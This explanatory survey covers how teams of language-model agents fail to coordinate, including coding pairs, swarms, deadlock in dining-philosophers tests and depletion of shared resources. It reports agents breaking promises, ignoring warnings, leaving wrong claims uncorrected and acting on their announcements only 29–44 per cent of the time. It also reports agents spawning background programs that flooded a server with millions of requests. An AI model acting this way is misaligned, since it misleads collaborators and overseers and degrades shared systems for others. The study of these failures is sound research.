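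On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. If each added agent brings another feature that must pass its tests, some of this decline would occur even without interference between agents. If two independent features both pass 68.6 per cent of the time, each passes about 83 per cent of the time. At that rate, three features would all pass 57 per cent of the time, and four would all pass 47 per cent of the time. The observed rates are 10 and 17 points lower, which suggests that larger teams had more trouble coordinating, though the sample is small.

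Messages reduced textual conflicts but didn't make the pairs more successful. The figures for GPT-5 show how the benefit disappeared:

| Share of tasks passed by GPT-5 pairs | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| After an ordinary merge | 13.9% | 20.4% |
| After also trying to keep both agents' lines | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| After also using the small model | 27.9% | 27.9% |

The agents used their messages mainly to agree on who would edit which lines. Pairs whose first message contained a plan had conflicts in 29.4 per cent of runs, compared with 51.5 per cent for the others. But a simple merging rule could resolve many of the conflicts that the messages prevented. Agreeing on line numbers can't prevent most of the remaining failures.

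One such failure involved Jinja, a library for producing web pages and other text from templates. Two agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups. Agent 1 added an option to distinguish "CA" from "ca", which was supposed to be off by default. Agent 2 added an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about files and line numbers. In one, agent 2 reported that agent 1's option was on by default, and agent 1 never corrected this. According to Khatua and colleagues, one sentence stating the right default would have prevented the failure.

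To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read the records of 50 unsuccessful runs. They attributed 21 (42 per cent) to wrong expectations, where an agent had clearly explained its work but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 16 (32 per cent), an agent didn't do what it had promised. The other 13 (26 per cent) were failures of communication, such as unanswered questions. These shares are only a rough guide, because they rest on the researchers' judgement of a small number of runs.

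Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange between two agents. One had written a pattern for recognising a type of identifier, and it warned the other that adding the same pattern would cause a conflict. The other ignored the warning, replying that it would add the complete section, including its partner's pattern. Its version of the pattern was wrong and ended up in the merged program. This resembles a lost update, except that the agent knew about the change it was replacing.

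Part of the difficulty was that each agent worked in its own sealed copy of the code, so an agent told "I have added the parameter" could not check. Seeing the partner's code seems to help far more than only hearing about it. In a later trial on 50 of the tasks, CooperBench found that pairs with messages alone passed 13, pairs that could also exchange code through Git passed 28, and a single agent passed 24.

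The gap between a single agent and a pair was smaller with a newer model, GPT-5.5. CooperBench (2026) reported that a single agent passed 56 per cent of the full set and pairs with a shared Git store passed 51 per cent. The gap had been about 20 points with GPT-5, but both the model and the way of sharing code had improved, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. When a lead agent combined both features into one version, the pass rate was 61 per cent.

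The shared store also introduced a new problem. In 32 per cent of the GPT-5.5 pairs, both agents submitted identical code. CooperBench explains this as each agent copying the other's changes until only one of the two features remained. That can't have happened every time. Only 13 per cent of the pairs merged cleanly, yet 51 per cent passed, so many of the identical or conflicting submissions must have contained both features. In 72 per cent of the failed pairs, the submitted code couldn't start the tests, so combining the features was a bigger obstacle than writing them.

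In the October 2026 revision of their study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human programmers solved nine tasks out of ten under the same constraints, while agents solved three. This suggests that the tasks are suitable for two workers. The best models also failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could implement its own feature alone, so weak coding skills can't explain the result.

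Agents building closely connected features may do better working in sequence than in parallel. In a small trial on 14 such tasks, CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) had agents work one after another, with each handing over a contract that the next one's code had to satisfy. They passed eight tasks. A single agent passed five, and two designs in which agents worked at the same time passed two and three. Working in sequence gives up most of the time a team was supposed to save, but no agent has to guess what another is about to change.

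### Building a game with up to 80 agents

The CooperBench agents had overlapping tasks from the start. In a larger experiment, Anthropic let agents decide how much to share. It had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a browser-based text fantasy game. The set-up was the same as in the search for security flaws, with a shared code repository added. Anthropic tried three prompts, which told the agents to form teams, gave them a list of team types, or put one agent in charge as chief executive, but the choice made little difference.

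Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that agents had merged by the end, and how much code the agents shared. For each file an agent had worked on, it found the proportion written by others. It then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written a larger share. Suppose an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another, and others wrote the rest. The agent's score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent scores 0 if it never touches a file containing anyone else's code, and close to 1 if it makes only small additions to other agents' files.

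| Models | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large swarms | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

The older models opened many pull requests that they then failed to merge. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both closed few of them. The requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Such a backlog tends to get worse, because every merge changes the shared version and can put the waiting requests in conflict with it. Larger swarms also have many more opportunities for conflict, since going from 10 agents to 80 raises the number of pairs that could clash from 45 to 3,160.

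Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work because each agent stayed largely within its own files, although no rule required this file ownership. When only one agent edits a file, textual conflicts can't occur there, so the agent's pull requests merge easily even if it understands little of what the others are doing. Lin's agents similarly avoided conflict by choosing small, safe changes.

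Working in separate files can be reasonable, and programmers often divide projects so that people rarely need to edit the same file. It causes problems when the parts have to fit together. In a fantasy game, for example, shops, fights and quests all need to change what the player is carrying. If the agent building each part writes its own version of the player's inventory, every pull request can merge and the player may still be unable to use a sword from the shop in a fight. The merged fraction would not reveal this, because it only counts whether changes merge without textual conflicts.

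Only Sonnet 5's agents both merged often and shared a lot of code. They may have been better at repairing pull requests after conflicts, or they may have merged smaller changes before the shared version changed, but the experiment doesn't identify the reason. It also isn't clear that sharing code improved the games, because they were bad with every model. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, and their controls were hard to understand.

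## Why do agents end up waiting for each other?

A lock protects a file by making other agents wait, and sometimes the wait never ends. Suppose two agents are organising a conference, and each has to change both the budget and the calendar. Agent A locks the budget, Agent B locks the calendar, and then each asks for the file the other has locked. If each keeps its own file locked until its job is done, neither can ever finish, which is called a deadlock.

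Agents can also stay busy without making progress, which programmers call livelock. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that works with any two numbers, such as budgets. Agent A has to set the food budget to half the travel budget, and agent B has to set the travel budget to half the food budget. Both budgets start at £800, and each agent gets a notice when the other changes something. Agent A sets food to £400, so agent B sets travel to £200. Agent A then corrects food to £100, agent B corrects travel to £50, and they never stop. If agent A had finished before agent B started, the job would have ended with £400 for food and £200 for travel.

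In plain stalling, an agent could act but doesn't. It may keep passing its turn, or wait for a message that nobody will send.

### The four Coffman conditions

In 1971 the computer scientist Edward Coffman and two colleagues described four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur.

| Condition | In the conference example | One way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion: only one agent at a time can use a resource | Only one agent can edit the budget | Give each agent its own copy |
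| Hold and wait: agents keep what they have while waiting for more | Agent A keeps the budget while it waits for the calendar | Make agents lock both files together or neither |
| No preemption: nobody can take a resource from its holder | Nobody can take the budget from agent A | Let a supervising program take it back |
| Circular wait: the chain of waiting agents closes on itself | A waits for B, and B waits for A | Make both agents lock the budget first |

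Removing any one of the four conditions is enough to prevent deadlock. Without mutual exclusion, no agent has to wait. If waiting agents hold nothing, no agent can be waiting for them. If a program can take the budget from agent A, agent B can finish. If the chain of waiting agents isn't a circle, the agent at its end isn't waiting for another agent, so it can finish and release what it holds.

Each remedy has a drawback. Separate copies have to be merged later. If an agent locks all its files at the start, other agents can't use them, even the ones it won't need until much later. Taking a file back can waste the work of the agent that held it. A fixed order requires agents to know in advance which files they will need, but they often find out only halfway through a job.

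### Five agents and five forks

The standard illustration is the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set as an exam exercise in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs two forks to eat. The philosophers and the forks are numbered from 1 to 5, so that philosopher 1 has fork 1 on the left and fork 2 on the right, and so on around the table to philosopher 5, who has fork 5 on the left and fork 1 on the right.

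If all five pick up their left fork at once, every fork is in someone's hand. Philosopher 1 waits for fork 2, which philosopher 2 holds, and so on round to philosopher 5, who waits for fork 1, so nobody can eat.

One fix is to require everyone to take the lower-numbered fork first. Philosophers 1 to 4 still start with their left fork, but philosopher 5 must start with fork 1. If philosopher 1 has already taken it, philosopher 5 waits with empty hands, which leaves fork 5 free for philosopher 4, who eats and puts down both forks. Philosopher 3 can then eat, followed by 2, 1 and finally 5. The rule always works because a philosopher holding a fork only waits for one with a higher number. The fork numbers therefore rise along any chain of waiting philosophers, so the chain can't loop back to its start.

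Philosophers may still never eat even if they can put a fork back down. If all five are identical, see the same thing and use no randomness, they always make the same move. They all pick up the left fork, find the right one missing, put the left one down and start again, a loop called livelock. None of them can ever eat, because if one held two forks, all five would, and there are only five forks.

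### What DPBench found

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) had language models play the philosophers. An episode lasts up to 30 steps. At each step, an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, release what it holds or wait. It can see what it is holding and whether the forks beside it are free, but not the rest of the table. An agent with both forks eats, then automatically puts them down and is hungry again. The standard instructions explain the problem, warn about deadlock and ask the agents to eat as many meals as possible and share them fairly.

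An episode ends and counts as a deadlock as soon as every agent is hungry and holds exactly one fork. This definition is strict, because the agents could still release their forks if the episode continued. The deadlock rate measures how often agents reach this state, but not whether they could have got out of it.

The table gives the results for five agents without messages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

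| | Episodes per test | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when agents take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34.2–74.2) | 60% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48.1–85.5) | 25% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

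Random choice deadlocked in 4 of 30 episodes, clearly fewer than Gemini's 27. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20, and its difference from random choice could easily be chance. Choosing at random also wastes many moves. Random agents ate 0.30 meals per step before their episodes ended, compared with about 0.45 each for GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok.

### Why random choice can beat reasoning

In one episode with three GPT-5.2 agents, each agent saw two free forks and decided to follow a consistent order by taking the right one first. They deadlocked immediately. Each was trying to apply the rule that a fixed order prevents deadlock, but the rule requires all agents to follow the same order, and "right first" means a different fork for each agent.

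Suppose each of five agents takes its left fork with probability *q* and its right fork otherwise. They all choose the same side with probability *q*⁵ + (1 − *q*)⁵. If each tosses a fair coin, this is about 6 per cent. If each takes the left fork 90 per cent of the time, it is 59 per cent. Agents that reason alike share such preferences, and a preference that would be harmless in one agent can leave them all waiting for each other when all five have it. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) points out that agents can all use the same random rule safely, as long as their draws are independent.

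The number of agents matters for the same reason. If each agent chooses a side by coin toss, three agents all choose the same side a quarter of the time, and ten agents do so only about once in 500 tries. Hasan and BusiReddyGari found that three GPT-5.2 agents deadlocked in 95 per cent of episodes. With ten agents, the deadlock rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and 16.7 per cent for Llama.

Such a large fall is plausible even if the agents' preferences stay the same, because an episode gives them many chances to close the circle. Suppose there are 20 chances and, on each one, five agents all reach left with probability 11 per cent. The circle then closes in about 90 per cent of episodes. With ten agents choosing independently, the probability that all reach left on a given chance is 11 per cent squared, or 1.2 per cent, and the circle closes in about 22 per cent of episodes.

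### Why Claude stalled when agents took turns

Taking turns should make the problem easier, since each agent can see which forks its neighbours have left free. It eliminated deadlock for three of the five models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60 per cent of episodes. In the action logs, about 36 per cent of moves by Claude's agents were waits, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini's. In the failed episodes that ran to the time limit, Claude's agents alternated between waiting and reaching for forks that weren't available, and no agent held two forks or put down the one it had.

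Hasan and BusiReddyGari count these episodes as deadlocks because the agents made no progress, though the full circle of five never formed. They suggest that Claude tended to wait by default. An agent that waits while holding a fork blocks its neighbour. The 60 per cent figure depends heavily on the definition of deadlock. Claude's agents ate more on average (0.078 meals per step) than Gemini's agents (0.057), which had a deadlock rate of zero.

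### Is the protocol or the model to blame?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the failure comes from the protocol, meaning the rules for when agents act, what they can tell one another and what instructions they receive. They base this mainly on changes they tried with Gemini:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all agents acting at once | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules, five agents | 30 | 90% | 0.146 |
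| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.532 |
| Told to predict what neighbours will do | 20 | 5% | 0.585 |
| Told to wait a turn or two sometimes | 20 | 0% | 0.275 |
| Given a rule for the order of forks | 20 | 0% | 0.733 |
| Ten agents | 30 | 10% | 1.111 |

One round of messages failed partly because of timing. Agents sent their messages along with their moves, so a neighbour read "I will take my left fork" only after the sender had moved. Agents also did what they had announced only 29 to 44 per cent of the time. With three rounds, agents discussed their plans before anyone moved, which took four to five times as many calls to the model. The benefit of three rounds may therefore come from talking before acting rather than from the number of rounds. Letting agents remember the previous three or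 five steps made no detectable difference.

The ordering rule told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. This prevents the circle, which forms only when every agent holds the fork on the same side. But the researchers had solved the problem for the agents, which only had to follow the rule. Throughput and fairness also didn't vary at all between the 20 episodes. The agents probably played out much the same episode each time, so the 20 episodes provide less evidence than 20 different ones would.

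Even after 20 independent successes, the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16 per cent. The changes to the prompt and the number of message rounds were tried only on Gemini, the worst performer, and all five models are now out of date. The cross-model results also count against the conclusion, because under identical rules GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 per cent of episodes and Gemini in 90 per cent, and their confidence intervals don't overlap.

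The same researchers found clearer differences between models in a later paper, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026). Five agents took turns in a random order for five rounds, with 30 episodes per model. Deadlock occurred in 10 per cent of episodes with Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 53.3 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 86.7 per cent with the small model Qwen3-14B. The rates can't be compared directly with DPBench's because the agents had different tools and had to put their forks down themselves.

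Agents could avoid deadlock and still eat little or nothing. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the models, averaged about 2.6 meals per 25-turn episode, although a meal takes at least three turns. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 16.7 per cent of episodes but never ate. It still scored 0.827, close to Grok 4.2's 0.848, because the scoring gave a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals.

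Newer models can often analyse a system that might deadlock. In *PetriBench*, Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026) gave models exact descriptions of systems in which steps use up and produce tokens, and asked questions such as whether the system could reach a state where no step was possible. Across all question types, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 96.4 per cent of the easy questions and 77.8 per cent of the hard ones. But an agent at the table may know exactly how the circle of waiting forms and still not know which fork its neighbours are about to take.

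On this evidence, the protocol and the model both matter. A sound ordering rule prevents the circle if every agent follows it, even when the agents would do badly without it. Without such a rule, the result depends a lot on the model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also caution that a rule in a prompt gives only limited and brittle guarantees, because it relies on every agent obeying. A program that grants locks only in the right order doesn't have this weakness.

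### Deadlocks and stalls in working systems

Deadlock also occurs in more realistic work. Lyu and colleagues gave pairs of agents office tasks and repairs on a live computer cluster, using ten pairs of tasks designed to interfere with each other. With ordinary locking, in which an agent locks everything it reads or changes until it finishes, the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial. The pairs of agents were only 1.04 times as fast as two agents working one after the other.

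The agents deadlocked because they read widely before starting work. Several agents can hold a read lock on the same file, but none can change the file while another agent holds one. Two agents that both begin by reading everything can therefore block each other as soon as both try to make a change. These deadlock rates come from tasks chosen to clash, so everyday work should produce fewer deadlocks.

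At Cursor, where 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three, Lin found other ways a lock could block everyone. Some agents failed while holding a lock, and some tried to take a lock they already held. Lin also gave agents a tool to wait for another agent to finish, but they rarely used it.

Other stalls happen when one agent fails to hand work to the next. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies problems that people reported with software for running teams of agents, and 22 per cent of them concerned how the software organised and ran the agents. One user's chain of agents stopped after the first agent, and another user's manager agent didn't pass queries on. Some of these problems may be ordinary software faults, but they still leave the other agents waiting.

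Agents can stall even when they have nothing to compete for. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to agree on one of these numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any number, and all could see one another's proposals. Of 600 runs without saboteurs, only 41.6 per cent ended in a valid agreement, and most of the failed runs reached the 50-round limit without agreeing. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen.

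If every agent had switched to the lowest number proposed, they would have agreed after one round. The models were small members of the Qwen3 family, and the larger did much better (67.4 per cent against 15.8), so current models may have little trouble with this task.

### Timeouts, leases and supervising processes

A timeout limits how long an agent may wait. If agent A can't get the calendar within five minutes, it releases the budget and tries again later, which lets agent B finish. But if both agents give up and try again at the same moments, the deadlock becomes a livelock. Random delays make this unlikely. If each agent waits a random whole number of minutes from 1 to 10, the chance that they choose the same delay is one in ten, and the chance that they do so three times in a row is one in 1,000.

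The right time limit is hard to choose for language models because they can take seconds or minutes to think. A long limit leaves everyone waiting when an agent crashes, while a short one cancels agents that are just slow. If a job takes twelve minutes and the limit is ten, the agent may keep restarting forever. Lyu and colleagues therefore ended a trial and counted it as a failure once an agent had to abandon its work five times in a row.

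A lease is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it, so a crashed agent can't block the others permanently. However, an agent may keep working after its lease has run out and overwrite another agent's changes. Suppose agent A takes a ten-minute lease on the budget, reads £1,000 and thinks for twelve minutes. After ten minutes agent B gets the lease, spends £200 and saves a balance of £800. If agent A then saves its old copy, agent B's purchase disappears. A lock without an expiry would have prevented this lost update by making agent B wait. A version check would reject agent A's save, but agent A would then have to redo its work.

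In *SyncPlan* (2026), a supervising program records which agent is waiting for which, checks at every time step for a circle of agents waiting for each other, and requests a new plan when it finds one. A database usually breaks such a circle by cancelling one of the jobs.

Lyu and colleagues measured the time lost when one agent's work is cancelled to break a deadlock. Agent A was repairing three services that ran the wrong version of some software, while agent B made a trial copy of one of them. The agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The supervising program cancelled agent B's work and released the locks agent B held. Agent B then had to wait for agent A to finish before starting again. The whole job took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer than the 50.2 seconds it took when the agents worked one after the other.

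Their own system avoids the circle by ranking the agents before they start. No agent waits for a lock. When a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has read, the system notifies the lower-ranked agent, which repairs only the affected part of its work. Notices never go the other way, so the agents can't keep correcting each other as they did with the food and travel budgets. With this system, the same repair job took 32.8 seconds.

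This approach depends on agents judging correctly whether a change affects them, which they failed to do in 5 of 100 trials. The system must also be able to undo most actions. It can't take back an email or a payment, so an agent must wait for every higher-ranked agent to finish before sending either.

Looking for circles of waiting agents doesn't catch every stall, since an agent that keeps passing its turn may not be waiting for any specific agent. A supervisor also has to check for progress, for example by counting finished tasks, and again has to choose a time limit. A supervisor that is a language model can also stall. Lin put one agent in charge of planning, assigning and checking the others' work, and it sometimes went to sleep at random or stopped running the other agents.

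## How do well-meaning agents exhaust a shared resource?

A common-pool resource, such as fish, money or computing time, is limited and open to several users, and what one takes is gone for the others. The best-known account of how people exhaust one is "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Herders share a pasture, and each keeps the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so they keep adding animals until the grass is gone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that people can avoid this. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises the methods she described: communities monitor how much each member takes, punish overuse in graduated steps and govern the resource at several levels.

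AI agents can exhaust a shared resource by misjudging how much they can take, even when they all want to preserve it. In Hardin's tragedy of the commons, by contrast, the herders overuse the pasture because each of them profits from doing so.

### The arithmetic of a shared lake

Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish and five agents harvest it at the start of each month. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, but the lake never holds more than 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, they leave 50, which doubles to 100 again, so the lake lasts forever. If each tries to take 12, the lake is empty in the third month:

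| Month | Stock at the start | Total demand | Left after the harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

The agents catch 160 tonnes in all. If they had taken 10 tonnes each, they would have caught 150 in the same three months and 600 in a year.

If the agents take a total of *H* tonnes a month, and *H* is more than 50, month *t* opens with this many tonnes for as long as the stock can meet the demand:

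2*H* − (2*H* − 100) × 2ᵗ⁻¹

Even a small excess harvest soon matters, because the monthly fall in the stock doubles each time. If four agents take 10 tonnes each and one takes 12, the total harvest *H* is 52 tonnes, and the lake holds 100, 96, 88, 72 and 40 tonnes at the start of the first five months. The agents then empty it in the fifth month.

The agents give up less fishing if they correct early. With 80 tonnes in the lake, they can take 30 in total, leave 50 and have a full lake the next month. If they wait until only 40 tonnes remain, they have to take nothing for a month and then 30 the month after to refill the lake.

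An agent can contribute to a collapse without being greedy, because it might misjudge the limit. After a month at 12 tonnes each, the lake still holds 80 tonnes, which looks healthy, and an agent that doesn't work out the next two months sees no reason to cut back. An agent can also know the limit and misjudge the others. Suppose all five know that they can take 50 tonnes between them, and each expects the other four to take 9 each, which seems to leave 14 for itself. If they all reason this way, they take 70 tonnes, the lake recovers only to 60, and another harvest of that size empties it. It is hard to divide the blame, because each agent was trying to stay within the limit.

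Copies of one model are more exposed to this because they tend to make the same mistake. Suppose each of five agents misses its fair share by about 2 tonnes. If their errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by 2 × √5, or about 4.5 tonnes. If all five take too much, the total is 10 tonnes too high, as in the table.

### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), the first simulation platform for testing whether language-model agents can sustain a shared resource. It has three scenarios, which all use the same mathematics. One is a fishery with the same numbers as the lake. In another, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture. In the third, factory owners decide how much to produce, and each unit pollutes 1 per cent of a river.

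Five copies of one model play for up to 12 months. Each month they privately choose how much to take, then see what everyone took and discuss it. If the stock falls below 5, it collapses for good. Piatti and colleagues measured how many months the resource survived, how often it lasted all 12, how much each agent collected and how equally they shared it. They also counted how often agents took more than the sustainable amount. Each model played 15 times, five in each scenario. Only five models in the main results ever kept a resource going for the full year:

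| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival, in months | Average total per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |

With several weaker models, the resource lasted exactly one month on average, and each agent took an average of 20 units. The five agents therefore took the entire stock of 100 units in the first month.

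Tests of separate skills suggest that poor judgement contributed heavily to the depletion. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest without any group discussion, even the best model chose a sustainable amount no more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that were better at working out the sustainable limit from what they expected the others to do also kept the resource going longer. This correlation fits the arithmetic of the lake, but more capable models may do better on both measures for other reasons.

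Discussion helped the agents conserve the resource. When the researchers stopped agents from talking in tests of the four models that had survived in more than 10 per cent of runs, overuse rose by 22 per cent. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable amount.

It also helped to have agents consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, which moral philosophers call universalisation. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, the resource lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. However, the stated amount was the sustainable limit, which the agents otherwise had to work out themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from thinking about everyone's behaviour and how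 much came from knowing the limit.

Yuan and colleagues tried something similar to their division of targets, without letting the agents talk. When the agents worked out a set of shares from the situation and each took its own share, they harvested 400 units in total, compared with 207 when they tried to predict one another.

### Which collapses are miscoordination?

GovSim's agents have different objectives, since each agent's reward is its own harvest. The instructions avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation. But as Piatti and colleagues point out, even a purely selfish agent has to hold back if it wants the largest harvest over time. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tonnes, while steady fishing would give each 120 tonnes in a year.

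One way to classify a collapse is by whether it would still have happened if every agent had pursued its own goal perfectly. If it would have, the agents' interests conflict; otherwise, the agents failed by their own standards, and it makes sense to call the collapse miscoordination. Piatti and colleagues tested a case closer to conflict by adding a newcomer to some groups and telling it to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent.

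Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated four households that shared an energy reserve. Each household was run by an agent, produced some electricity by day, and could draw on the reserve at night. The researchers told each agent to maintain its own supply throughout the run, and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. The agents couldn't communicate. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve, which refilled fastest when it was half full.

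GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could regrow by up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round, but all three ran it down when the maximum was 9.17. Early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum regrowth, and the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds. The agents could have avoided this by switching off some appliances or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

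Self-interested households were calculated to preserve the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95 per cent of the previous round's, but to drain it at 90 per cent. Service 20 rounds away counts for about 36 per cent of today's in the patient case and 12 per cent in the impatient one. The agents were told to keep the supply going throughout the run, but they behaved like the impatient households and so, by this test, defeated their own goals. All 180 runs had four agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether one agent managing the whole reserve would also have drained it. If it would, the cause is poor planning more than poor coordination.

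In a one-off dilemma, self-interest leads directly to the bad result. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told six models to maximise their own points in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players score 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator scores 3. The average result was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). This is conflict rather than miscoordination, because the agents were following their instructions.

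Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules so that cooperating could pay:

| Change to the game | Average result |
|---|---|
| Players can sign contracts to pay one another for particular moves | 0.80 |
| Players can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 0.70 |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 0.59 |
| Players change partners and see their new partner's record | 0.32 |
| They also see the records of that partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |

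These remedies work by giving each agent an incentive to cooperate. Agents that already want to preserve a lake but misjudge how much they can take from it need better information instead.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three small models write strategies for sharing a resource, some with instructions to favour the group and others to favour themselves. Each model then turned its strategies into programs, which let the researchers run groups of up to 256 players. In each of 20 rounds, a player took either half or all of its equal share of the current stock. If everyone took half, the stock recovered fully, but if everyone took their full share in a single round, the stock never grew back.

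Groups made up entirely of group-minded strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every size. Groups of four using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's strategies also did well, but groups of 64 scored only 50 per cent on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. Gemini wrote every strategy in those groups under an instruction to serve the group, so this is miscoordination. Its group-minded strategies showed restraint in only 33 per cent of the situations tested, compared with 51 per cent for Claude's and 67 per cent for GPT's.

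Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who copied the models and instructions of users who did better. With groups of 64, only 19 per cent of users still favoured the group by the end, and the result fell to 15 per cent of the scale. With groups of four, 56 per cent still favoured the group, and the result was 91 per cent of the scale. The decline came from conflict, because users did better for themselves by switching to selfish instructions.

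Telling agents to pursue a shared goal is only weak evidence that they will. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told ten agents to maximise the whole system's revenue and gave them tasks that required information held by others. Sharing information carried no penalty and the sender kept a copy, so nothing could run out. Teams of OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, completed only 17 per cent as many tasks as perfect play. They reached 95 per cent when a program answered all requests automatically, but only 15 per cent when a program made the requests and the agents just had to answer them. The agents could do the work, but they often didn't send what others needed.

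### Floods of requests

Agents can waste a server's capacity by all sending requests at once, though they can't use it up permanently because it renews every second. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

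Asking more often makes sense for each agent individually. Suppose ten agents each ask once a second and the system fills its places by picking requests at random, so each agent gets a tenth of them. If one agent starts asking 30 times a second, it makes 30 of every 39 requests and gets about 77 per cent of the places. If all ten do the same, each gets a tenth again, but the system has 30 times as many requests to handle as it did at the start.

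Anthropic warns that a resource can suddenly become scarce when agents think alike. It suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says the result would depend on their instructions and motivations. Agents all run by one owner lose nothing by agreeing to ask less often, but if each cares only about its own jobs, each is tempted to break the agreement. The published figures don't show how much work the flood of requests prevented, because they leave out how many jobs the system could have accepted.

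Similar overloads happen outside experiments. Willis and colleagues mention programs that gathered training data for language models and accidentally took down small code-hosting sites by sending them too much traffic. *AgentRM* (2026) describes a fault reported in OpenClaw, a program for running agents on one's own computer. A runaway loop of automatic check-ins made so many requests that the provider limited every agent in the system.

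Agents often make a shortage worse because they can't see its cause. *ToolSched* (2026) explains that agents on one machine usually run in separate containers and don't know about one another. If a command fails because other agents are using the memory, an agent may keep retrying, which adds to the load. Failures can also waste many tokens. *HiveMind* (2026) estimates that one coding session uses 50,000 to 500,000 tokens, and an agent typically can't recover if a request to its model fails partway through.

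Operating systems and the internet have dealt with similar problems for decades, and *HiveMind* applies their methods to agents. One method limits how many agents can start at once, and another gives each agent a budget. A third comes from the internet, where a sender speeds up gradually until it detects congestion, then slows down sharply. An agent making eight requests a minute might drop to four after a rejection, then try five, six and seven. This method works even if no agent knows how many others there are.

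### A full server beside an idle one

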